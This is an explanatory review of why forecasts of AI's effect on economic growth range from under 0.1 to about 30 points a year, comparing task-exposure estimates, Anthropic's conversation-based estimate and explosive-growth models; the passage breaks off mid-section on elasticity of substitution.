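# Why estimates of AI's economic impact differ so widely, and which methods to trust

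## What the estimates measure and how far apart they are

Estimates of AI's economic impact measure how much AI adds, or will add, to what a country or the world produces. Banks, universities, international bodies and AI research groups have published them steadily since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, while the world economy has lately grown about 3% a year. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about how economies work, but some of it arises only because the estimates are expressed in different units.

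### GDP, productivity and TFP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. To avoid counting the same work twice, statisticians sum each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that buys flour for $1 and sells the loaf for $3 has added $2. Likewise, when a law firm pays for an AI service, statisticians count the payment in the AI company's sales and subtract it from the law firm's value added. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world.

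Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. GDP growth is roughly the growth of labour productivity plus the growth of hours worked, so a productivity gain raises GDP by the same percentage only if total hours worked stay the same.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is narrower. It is the output growth left over after growth in labour and capital is accounted for. Economists usually write the accounting like this:

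output growth = TFP growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of national income, about one third. If a firm buys every employee a faster computer, output per hour may rise with no gain in TFP, because the extra equipment explains the extra output. Economists call this capital deepening.

Growth in TFP also raises labour productivity through investment. When TFP rises, investment pays better, and over the long run capital tends to grow in step with output. By the formula, labour productivity then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by (1 − α), or about one and a half times as fast as TFP. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. The same forecast puts the gain in labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 0.9 points a year.

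### Four distinctions that change the number

AI could raise the level of output once, or it could raise the growth rate, which would add to output every year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects almost entirely a level gain. Its paper *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projects that AI will make US productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The addition to annual growth is mostly temporary. It rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032, then fades to a permanent addition of less than 0.04 points.

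Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combined both effects in a 2023 essay for the Brookings Institution. They assumed an 18% rise in productivity spread over ten years, plus a permanent extra point of growth a year from faster innovation. Together these add about 2.8 points a year to growth in the first decade and one point a year after that. Over 20 years output nearly doubles, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

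Ten-year totals and yearly figures are easy to confuse because both are given as percentages. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.71% over ten years. That is 0.07 percentage points a year (the tenth root of 1.0071, minus one). The journal version of his paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, lowers the total to 0.66%, which still rounds to 0.07 a year. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund projected gains of about 1% for Europe over five years. Their total is only slightly higher than Acemoglu's, but the yearly gain is nearly three times as large because the period is half as long.

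At larger rates, compounding starts to matter. An extra 1.5 points a year adds about 16% after ten years, slightly more than the 15% from simple addition. At 30% a year, the economy ends the decade nearly 14 times its original size, compared with four times if growth did not compound. Even modest rates produce large gains in dollars. *AI and Future Growth* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, applies an extra 1.3 points a year to a US economy of about $32 trillion. The gain is $416 billion after one year and a little over 13% of GDP after ten.

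Forecasts are also easy to confuse with measurements of the past. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. This is a measurement of spending as a share of GDP, so it doesn't show that a forecast of 1.5 points of extra growth has nearly come true. Arnon's figure of 0.01 points for 2025 refers to a year that is over, but it comes from a projection rather than official statistics.

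The remaining distinction is between what AI could add and what people expect it to add by a given date. Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year over the ten years following widespread adoption, but they set no date for that adoption. Seven months later, the bank added only 0.1 points to its forecast of US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). The two estimates are compatible, but the larger one has spread much more widely. Arnon similarly estimates that about 40% of US GDP is open to automation by generative AI, but expects just under 10% of current GDP to be affected over time, since much of the work would not be worth automating.

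### The headline forecasts on one scale

In November 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham gathered 14 forecasts and expressed each as an addition to annual growth. The table takes nine of them from his *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and adds what each yearly figure comes to over a decade. The OECD's later study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extends the OECD's US estimates to other large rich countries. The forecasts at the top of the range come from two models of much more capable AI, one in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and the other Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, *GATE* (2025).

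| Forecast | Points a year | After ten years | What it measures | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | +0.7% | TFP | US |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | 0.15 | +1.5% | TFP and GDP | US |
| Misch and colleagues (IMF) | 0.2 | +1% after five years | Productivity | Europe |
| *Miracle or Myth* (OECD) | 0.25–0.6 | +2.5% to +6% | TFP | US |
| G7 economies (OECD) | 0.4–1.3 | +4% to +14% | Labour productivity | US, UK and similar |
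| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | 1.5 | +16% | Labour productivity, once adoption is wide | US |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | about +30% | Productivity and output | US |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | 5.2 times the size | Total growth after full automation | A model advanced economy |
| *GATE* (Epoch AI) | 30 | 13.8 times the size | Total growth of world output | World |

The Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs figures look alike but differ about tenfold, because Penn Wharton's 1.5% is the total gain by 2035 and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is the gain every year. A newer official estimate belongs near the top of the table. The think tank Third Way reports in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the US Congress's budget forecasts, estimated that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade.

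Even on one scale, the rows measure slightly different things. Goldman's 1.5 is about 21 times Acemoglu's 0.07, but Goldman's figure is for labour productivity and Acemoglu's is for TFP. Multiplying Acemoglu's figure by the one and a half derived above roughly corrects for this and narrows the gap to about 14-fold, which is still very large. The estimates also vary by country. In the OECD estimates, gains are up to 50% smaller in some other G7 economies than in the US and UK, and Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives 0.7 to 1.3 points for most emerging economies, where more people work in farming and construction.

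The forecasts also draw on one another. Penn Wharton and the IMF both adapted Acemoglu's framework, so the closeness of their results to his is weaker confirmation than it looks. Cunningham lists the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, at 2.5 points. Its economists assumed AI's effect on productivity rather than estimating it. They set it at 1.5 points a year, based partly on Goldman Sachs and the Brookings essay, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30% higher after ten years, once investment and links between industries responded.

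The two bottom rows need the most care. Both give total growth rather than the amount AI adds. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario already grows at about 2%, so AI adds about 16 points of their 18%. The 18% is also the steady rate reached after machines can do every task, which takes 20 years in that scenario, so it is not an average for the coming decade. *GATE*'s 30% is growth in world output. Subtracting the usual 3% from it would not quite give AI's contribution, because *GATE* leaves out productivity growth from other sources.

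Both figures are also conditional, because they describe what follows if AI automates a great deal of work. According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), growth above 30% in *GATE* requires AI that can do close to 50–70% of tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announcement advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions, and Cunningham quotes the paper's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Turning such a scenario into a forecast requires a probability that its condition will be met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists gave a related scenario, exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, a 14% chance. That number shows how far a possible outcome can be from the expected one, but it cannot be multiplied by 18 or 30,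 because the scenario is not the same as full automation.

### How a 250-fold gap became 25-fold

Even careful writers confuse these units. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Shenk (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years with Korinek's 18% a year and calls the difference 25-fold. That figure comes from dividing a single year's growth by a decade's total. As yearly rates, the estimates are about 0.07% and 18%, a gap of about 250-fold, or about 225-fold after subtracting the 2% of ordinary growth included in the 18%. If the economy grew 18% a year for a decade, the total gain would be 423%, roughly 600 times Acemoglu's.

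The mistake makes the disagreement look ten times smaller than it is. Different values for a few inputs could explain a 25-fold gap between two economists' estimates, but a gap of more than 200-fold suggests that the estimates describe different events, as they do here. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI on a limited set of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh worked out what an economy would look like once there were no tasks left that only people could do.

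The article's headline figure also has a units problem. It puts the gap between forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, after applying all the growth rates, including those for the world economy, to US GDP. But growth of 30% a year would take a $32 trillion economy to about $440 trillion in ten years, so the gap can get near a quadrillion only if several years' output is added together.

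### Four kinds of estimate

Most of the forecasts between 0.07 and 1.5 points start from task exposure, a rating of whether AI could do or speed up each task in existing jobs. They estimate only how much productivity would rise if firms used AI, roughly as we know it, in the work people do now. The double-digit figures come from growth models, in which AI becomes a substitute for workers in general and part of the extra output goes into building more AI. These models estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did most or all of the work.

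Surveys of firms and workers mainly cover the present and recent past. They record who uses AI, how often, and whether users have noticed any change in their output or headcount. A survey that finds little effect in 2025 does not contradict Goldman's 1.5 points, which apply only after adoption has become widespread, but it is evidence about how soon that might happen.

Revenue and computing figures, which come from the AI industry itself, measure how much customers pay for AI and how quickly the capacity to supply it is growing. Sales are a poor guide to the total benefit because a user may gain far more from a product than its price, and GDP largely leaves out this surplus. But firms record sales as they happen, so sales figures can show a change of pace well before productivity statistics do.

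## Estimates from task exposure: from under 1% in a decade to 1.5 points a year

A task-exposure estimate starts with a list of the tasks people do at work. Researchers judge which tasks AI could speed up, work out what share of the economy those tasks make up, and multiply that share by the saving on each task. The calculation is simple enough that a reader who doubts the result can find the input responsible. Many of the inputs are debatable, and economists who put different numbers into the same formula in the same year got results that differed by a factor of ten.

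### How raters score exposure

Nearly everyone takes the list from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. One of an acute care nurse's tasks is to set up and monitor equipment such as ventilators. One of an online merchant's is to email customers confirming that an order has shipped. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that Acemoglu and many others have since used. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from 1,016 occupations and sorted them into three classes:

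- **E0, no exposure:** a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chat model on its own can cut the time by at least half at the same quality.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the model alone cannot do this, but software built on top of it could.

"The same quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The team calls the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. A task on which AI saves a third of the time does not count as exposed.

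The share of the economy that is exposed then depends on how much weight E2 gets. Human raters put 15% of tasks in E1. Adding E2 at half weight gives 31%, and at full weight 47%. GPT-4, which rated the same tasks, gave 14%, 35% and 56%. The study therefore supports any figure from about 15% to 56%, depending on how much weight the reader gives to software that mostly did not exist in 2023. With E2 at half weight, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

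The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but knew little about most of the occupations. Their ratings of direct exposure matched GPT-4's on 81% of tasks, but each side put only about one task in seven in that class, and two raters who picked that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was just 0.22. On the widest measure of exposure, they agreed on 82% of tasks, where chance would give about 50%. The human and GPT-4 ratings were therefore similar on which tasks AI might eventually affect, but not on which it could already do. GPT-4's ratings also changed with the wording of the instructions, and two versions of the rubric produced direct-exposure scores that correlated at 0.61.

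Eloundou and colleagues gave no dates and did not distinguish tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help people do. Their scores measure technical potential, and turning them into a growth estimate takes several more assumptions.

### From tasks to GDP

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, supplies the link. A small efficiency gain in one activity raises TFP by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For the whole economy:

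TFP growth = sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × productivity gain in that task)

The theorem applies to competitive markets with constant returns to scale, where prices reflect what each task is worth. It is exact only for small changes. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, firms shift a little work and spending between tasks, which adds almost nothing to the total gain. After a large change, these shifts can raise or lower the total substantially, depending on the elasticity of substitution.

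Economists don't have a productivity gain for each of 19,000 tasks, so they use averages:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share of it profitable to automate × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu filled in these four inputs in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. For exposure he used a finer GPT-4 rating from the Eloundou data, which scored how much of each task AI could do in steps of 25%. He kept only tasks that scored above 50%, weighted occupations by their total wages, and arrived at 20% of GDP. A study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) suggested that AI would be worth its cost in 23% of exposed tasks, which brings the affected part of the economy down to 4.6% of GDP. He put the labour cost saving at 27%, the average of a trial on office writing and one on customer service. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed work, so total costs there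 fall by 14.4%. Multiplying everything:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% in ten years

Acemoglu estimates that AI will cut costs by a seventh on less than a twentieth of the economy. Even with the extra investment that higher productivity brings, he expects it to raise GDP by only 0.93% to about 1.56% over the decade.

### Where a tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed the inputs. Their central estimate is:

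0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% in ten years

That is about 0.68 points a year, against Acemoglu's 0.07. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs behind the two estimates. Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, so each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of its own ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. Exposure accounts for ln 3.0 ÷ ln 10.3, or 47%, of the gap.

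| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain in ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Four fifths of the gap therefore comes from different estimates of how much of the economy AI will reach within ten years, and a sixth from different estimates of how much it helps where people use it. The last 3% arises only because Aghion and Bunel took the 57% from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. Putting 57% back into his formula gives 0.71%, the total he originally published.

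The 60% exposure figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) that compared AI with the abilities a job requires rather than the tasks it contains. This definition covers much more work, since almost any office job calls for abilities such as understanding speech or reasoning from examples. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study does not give a share of GDP, and they assume that the share would be similar. They also cite a task-based study that found 18.5% for advanced countries, close to Acemoglu's 20%. Using 60% is a problem because they multiply it by savings from trials on tasks that suited AI well. The wider the definition of exposure, the less likely the average exposed task is to resemble those in the trials.

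But 20% now looks low. It reflects GPT-4's assessments from 2023, and Acemoglu set aside the widest exposure measure as unlikely to come true soon. Developers have since built much of the software that tasks in the E2 class require. A figure between 20% and the widest measure seems more defensible today than either.

The dispute over profitability is easier to judge. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at current costs, US firms would gain from using computer vision in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that holding this figure constant for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. The share would rise to about 50% within ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, the recent rate for computing, and to about 80% if they halved every year. Aghion and Bunel add that computer vision is only one branch of AI and has progressed less dramatically than some others.

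Acemoglu anticipated both points in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He wrote that applying the 23% to all of AI is "not an innocuous step", but he had no other source for the figure. He also argued that cheaper chips would not lower total costs in proportion, because firms must still pay for programming and data. He considered even a 10% annual fall in costs quite aggressive, and calculated that it would raise the profitable share to 30% and the ten-year TFP gain to about 0.9%.

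Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument. A firm that wants a computer vision system usually has to install cameras and train the software on its own images, while a language model comes ready-made and the firm can pay by the month. Fixed costs like those of a vision system make automation unprofitable for small firms, so a figure from computer vision probably understates the share for language models. Firms may still be slow to adopt AI where it would be profitable, and neither the 23% nor the 50% figure measures that.

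### Easy tasks, hard tasks and what the formula leaves out

Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is too high, mainly because the trials used to estimate the cost savings covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy-to-learn task, such as boiling an egg, anyone can check the result, and the result depends in a simple way on what the worker does. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on the context and there is no clear measure of success, so an AI model can learn only by imitating people who may be mediocre at the task themselves.

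To separate easy tasks from hard ones, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* sorts 4,089 exposed tasks using the verb in each description, the broader activity the task belongs to and a statistical model trained on 500 tasks that Acemoglu's assistant classified by hand. It classes drafting, grading and transcribing as easy, and advising, diagnosing and caring as hard. About 73% of exposed work, weighted by wages, is easy. For the rest, Acemoglu assumes a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer service trial found. This lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

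The distinction makes sense, but the 7% is a guess, and Acemoglu presents it as one. Even if the savings on hard tasks were zero, the total would only fall to about 0.48%. The total depends almost entirely on the inputs that determine how much work AI reaches.

The formula's larger omissions are new products, new kinds of work and faster science, because it covers only savings on work that people already do. Acemoglu discusses all three, but leaves out AI's effect on science because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". He made that judgement in 2024, and nothing in the model supports it. He accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more substantially, but warns that some, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks, would do harm. In a calculation that he calls very speculative, these harmful activities add 2% to GDP while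 making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

He also lists reasons why the gains might come more slowly. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and one study of earlier digital technology predicted that reorganising firms around it would hold back the gains for at least 20 years.

Aghion and Bunel also leave out faster science, so they treat their result as a lower bound, although they worry that a few large technology firms could stifle competition and reduce the gains. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. As a check, they compared AI with earlier technologies, without using exposure scores. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when factories adopted electricity, and in the US it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI matches either of these, it will add 0.8 to 1.3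 points a year. The comparison is useful for showing what large technologies have done before, but it assumes that AI will have a similar effect, which is still in question.

The formula's results are very sensitive to its inputs. According to the MIT Stone Center, a 2026 model from the Anthropic Institute has three scenarios, in which AI affects 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030 and firms use it in 20%, 40% or 60% of the cases where it applies. The cost of each such case falls by about 26%, 36% or 55%. TFP growth then rises by 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 points a year. The lowest scenario produces about the same total gain as Acemoglu's forecast, but in six years instead of ten, and the highest produces three times the annual gain that Aghion and Bunel estimate. Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the lowest and highest scenarios, but the results differ by a factor of 17.

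### How other forecasters depart from the formula

Goldman Sachs' March 2023 estimate of 1.5 points a year for the US uses the bank's own exposure scores and doesn't adjust for whether using AI would be profitable. It assumed that workers whose jobs AI partly covers would become more productive, at about the rates found in early studies, and that most people displaced by AI would find other work and add to output there. Applying Acemoglu's 23% adjustment for profitability would remove more than three quarters of any estimate. But Goldman Sachs described what happens once adoption is widespread, and by then AI may well be profitable in most places where it can do the work. The bank also forecast a 7% rise in world GDP, or about $7 trillion, which *The simple macroeconomics of AI* cites next to the US figure. Spread over ten years, 7% is about 0.7 points a year, less than half the US rate.

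The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm, published the largest dollar figures in 2023. Acemoglu quotes it as putting AI's potential at $17.1 to $25.6 trillion. This is what the uses McKinsey identified would be worth each year if firms across the world adopted them fully. It has no date attached, so it is not a forecast of GDP in any particular year. By Goldman Sachs' figures, the world economy was worth about $100 trillion, so McKinsey's potential is 17% to 26% of world output. Reaching it over ten years would add about 1.6 to 2.3 points a year to growth, while reaching it over thirty would add only 0.5 to 0.8. McKinsey also published growth rates of up to 1.5 to 3.4 points a year in advanced economies, but these cover robots and other automation along with AI, so they do not belong in a comparison of AI forecasts.

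The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* stays closer to Acemoglu but works industry by industry. It combines exposure and savings with likely adoption rates, then adds up the results using a model of how industries buy from one another. This captures two effects that a single average leaves out. Cheaper legal or software services lower costs for every firm that buys them. But customers may not buy much more of a service that has become cheaper, so the industries AI improves can shrink as a share of spending while those it barely affects grow.

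Differences between industries also explain why estimates differ between countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* estimates the gains for each country under slow, medium and fast adoption. The range is 0.4 to 1.3 points for the US and UK, which specialise in finance and information technology, but only 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan. For any one country, the estimate under fast adoption is three to four times the estimate under slow adoption.

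Penn Wharton's version of Acemoglu's framework starts from exposure of 40% of GDP, twice his figure. Applying Acemoglu's 23% to that 40% would give 9.2%, close to the share of just under 10% that Penn Wharton expects AI to affect, so the two hardly differ on profitability. Unlike Acemoglu, Penn Wharton spreads adoption over decades, which is why its estimate of the total gain keeps rising long after 2035.

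Many readers see these forecasts only in summary tables, which are sometimes wrong. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), published by an investment firm, lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, but their central estimate is 0.68 and their historical comparison gives 0.8 to 1.3.

### Anthropic's estimate from real conversations

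In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based an estimate on records of how people had used AI instead of ratings of what AI could do. It sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude's website and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, weighted the tasks by working time and wages, and assumed that AI saved no time on tasks missing from the sample. It also assumed that the whole US economy would adopt current models within ten years. On these assumptions, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth.

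An 80% cut in time makes a worker five times as fast, and the calculation uses the logarithm of that, about 1.6. Growth of 1.8 points a year for a decade is about 0.18 in logarithms. Dividing 0.18 by 1.6 suggests that the gains come from roughly 11% of paid work, about two and a half times the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected AI to affect. The gain on each task differs more, since 1.6 is about six times the 0.27 that Acemoglu used. The estimate therefore depends most on whether people really finish these tasks five times as fast.

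The gain also depends on what workers do with the time they save. If a worker spends a tenth of the day on reports and AI makes that part five times as fast, writing the same number of reports takes 8% off the day's work, enough to raise output by about 9%. The standard calculation gives 17% because it assumes that the worker still spends a tenth of the day on reports and writes five times as many, and that the extra reports are worth having, though each is worth less than before. This is what an elasticity of substitution of 1 means. Hulten's theorem justifies ignoring the elasticity only when gains are small, so it matters here.

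Anthropic (2026) addressed this problem and another in January. It used conversations from November 2025 and reduced the time saved on each task according to how often Claude succeeded at it. This cut the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for the website and 1.0 for the API, the service through which firms build Claude into their own software. The figures fall to 0.8 and 0.6 with an elasticity of 0.5, which means that slow tasks hold up fast ones. Without the allowance for failures, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise the estimate to between 2.2 and 2.6. The revised range of 0.6 to 1.2 overlaps with the OECD's figures for the US and is well below the first version's headline figure of 1.8.

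The same data count somewhat against Acemoglu's assumption of small savings on hard tasks. On the website, Claude's success rate fell only slightly, from 70% on tasks that required less than a high school education to 66% on college-level ones. The estimated speed-up rose from nine times for high school work to twelve times for college work. Even after allowing for failures, Anthropic found larger gains on more complex tasks. But a college-level task can still have an answer that is easy to check, and Claude itself judged the education level, the speed-up and the success.

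### Who judges the time saved

Using Claude to estimate its own benefits is an obvious weakness, particularly since Anthropic sells it. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a respectable result, given that Claude saw only a title and a description, and it means that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, at least in software.

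A growth estimate needs more than that. Claude tended to overestimate overall, and if it overestimates how long people would have needed without AI, the estimated savings will be too large. The test also covered only the time needed without AI, not the time people took with it. A transcript is a poor record of the latter because it leaves out any work done after the conversation. People may spend another hour correcting the draft, testing the code or looking up the references.

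Even a little such work changes the result a lot. An 80% saving cuts the average task from 90 minutes to 18. If the user then spends half an hour checking the answer, the total is 48 minutes, and the worker is less than twice as fast instead of five times as fast. If that were typical, the original estimate of 1.8 points a year would fall to about 0.7. Anthropic acknowledges that uncounted work probably inflates its figures, and notes that controlled trials have generally found smaller savings: 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and, in one case, a loss of time. Some of those trials used older models, so current models may save more time than the trials suggest. In June, Anthropic (2026) said it had previously been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and reported the first results from a survey of users. Asking users is better than asking Claude, but users can also misjudge how much time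 they save.

Anthropic's calculation also has a selection problem. People bring Claude the reports it can help with and write the others themselves, but the calculation applies the saving from the first kind to all report-writing in the economy. On the other hand, assuming that AI does not improve for ten years and leaving out tasks that people had not yet tried both lower the estimate. Anthropic suggests that its estimate could be roughly a lower bound as models progress. That may be right for the long run, but the original 1.8 is more likely too high than too low as a measure of what the models of 2025 could do.

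### Whether exposure scores agree with each other and with actual use

Different exposure scores pick out quite different jobs. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), compares how seven of them correlate with wages. Frey and Osborne's influential 2017 score has a correlation of −0.56, meaning that lower-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. The correlation is +0.54 for a score by Felten and colleagues and +0.42 for Eloundou's. Manual and engineering jobs top some of the lists, while mathematical and analytical jobs top others.

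Progress in the technology explains part of this. Frey and Osborne were thinking of machines that would take over routine work, and treated creative and social skills as barriers to automation. The scores designed with language models in mind all show higher exposure in better-paid jobs, so they agree fairly well on which kinds of work AI affects. Eloundou and colleagues found that six earlier measures, together with wages, accounted for 60% to 72% of the variation in their own.

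Agreement on how to rank jobs isn't enough to forecast growth, though. Even if every score placed programmers above nurses and nurses above roofers, the exposed share of GDP could be 18.5% or 68%, the two ends of the range that Aghion and Bunel found in the literature, depending on the cutoff for counting a job as exposed. The scores don't determine that cutoff. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also argue that there is no accepted interpretation of an exposure score. A high score might mean that a job will disappear, that it will change, or that the worker will need retraining. The scores are also based on how work is organised now, although firms often reorganise work to get the most out of a new technology. And they contain no information about prices, costs or the likelihood of adoption.

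Records of actual use broadly support the scores. Eloundou and colleagues expected high exposure in programming and writing, and little in manufacturing, farming and mining. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations on Claude's website and nearly half of its API traffic, while Anthropic found few tasks from construction, restaurants or retail. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that by February people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. So use has spread across many occupations, as the scores implied it could. But this count includes any task that appears in the data, however rarely people use Claude for it, and the ten most common tasks still made up 19% of conversations. The data also cover only one company's users, who do more programming than most.

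The match is looser within individual jobs, which affects any estimate that simply counts tasks. Claude's users had covered only two of the nine tasks that O*NET lists for data entry workers, but one of them, entering data, takes up most of the day, and Claude does it well. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research on which they spend most of their time. Anthropic therefore weighted each task by hours and success rate, which moved data entry workers, medical transcriptionists and radiologists up the list and microbiologists down. Even this measure can mislead, because a conversation that matches a task does not always replace it. A teacher may ask Claude for help with a lecture and then spend just as long giving it.

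## Growth models that predict double-digit growth, and the economists who doubt them

Exposure estimates count only the savings on existing work, while growth models also count the effect of reinvesting part of the extra output in more machines. If machines can do nearly every task, this reinvestment matters far more than the initial savings, and textbook equations give growth of 20% or 30% a year. Most economists who doubt such growth accept the equations but doubt that machines will do enough of the tasks, soon enough, for the equations to apply.

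### The case for explosive growth

In an ordinary growth model, investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. The number of workers rises slowly, so each new machine adds less output than the one before, just as a tenth screen helps a programmer far less than a second one does. Eventually all investment goes toward replacing machines that wear out, and from then on only better technology can make people richer.

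A machine that can do a whole job changes this. Whoever buys one gets the equipment and the worker together, so the millionth machine is worth as much as the first. In the simplest version of the model, output is proportional to the stock of machines:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

Full automation produces explosive growth only if the machines are cheap compared with what they make. US capital is worth roughly three and a half years of output, so each dollar of capital corresponds to about 29 cents of output a year. At that ratio, a fully automated economy that invested a fifth of its output and lost 5% of its capital to wear each year would grow by only 0.7% a year. If machines instead produced output worth their cost in seven months, the same economy would grow by nearly 30% a year.

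Mainstream economists have also discussed this possibility. In a 2014 paper for the San Francisco Fed, quoted in the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, John Fernald and Charles Jones wrote that growth rates "could explode" if capital can replace labour entirely. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy adds a historical argument. For most of the past, more ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas, and growth sped up. This loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems, which can also produce ideas.

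Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by 30%, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. They find the case for such growth serious but warn against high confidence, because the case applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even, provided that developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

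Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a model in which tasks differ in complexity and machines take over the simpler ones first. The result depends crucially on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. Wages can rise forever if people always have harder tasks to move on to, but if there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, growth settles at the high rate and wages collapse. Machines reach the limit after 20 years in one scenario and after five in a faster one. The paper attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, and it also includes a case in which the fixed supply of something, such as land, holds growth back.

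In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, the pace of automation depends on investment. Spending on chips and software increases the computing power available to AI, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho write that they were surprised to see effects this large so far short of full automation. They add that the timing depends on how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest, and this bottleneck is also the economists' main objection.

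### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose 30% of work, measured by what people spend on it, becomes free overnight, and the workers who did it move to the other 70%.

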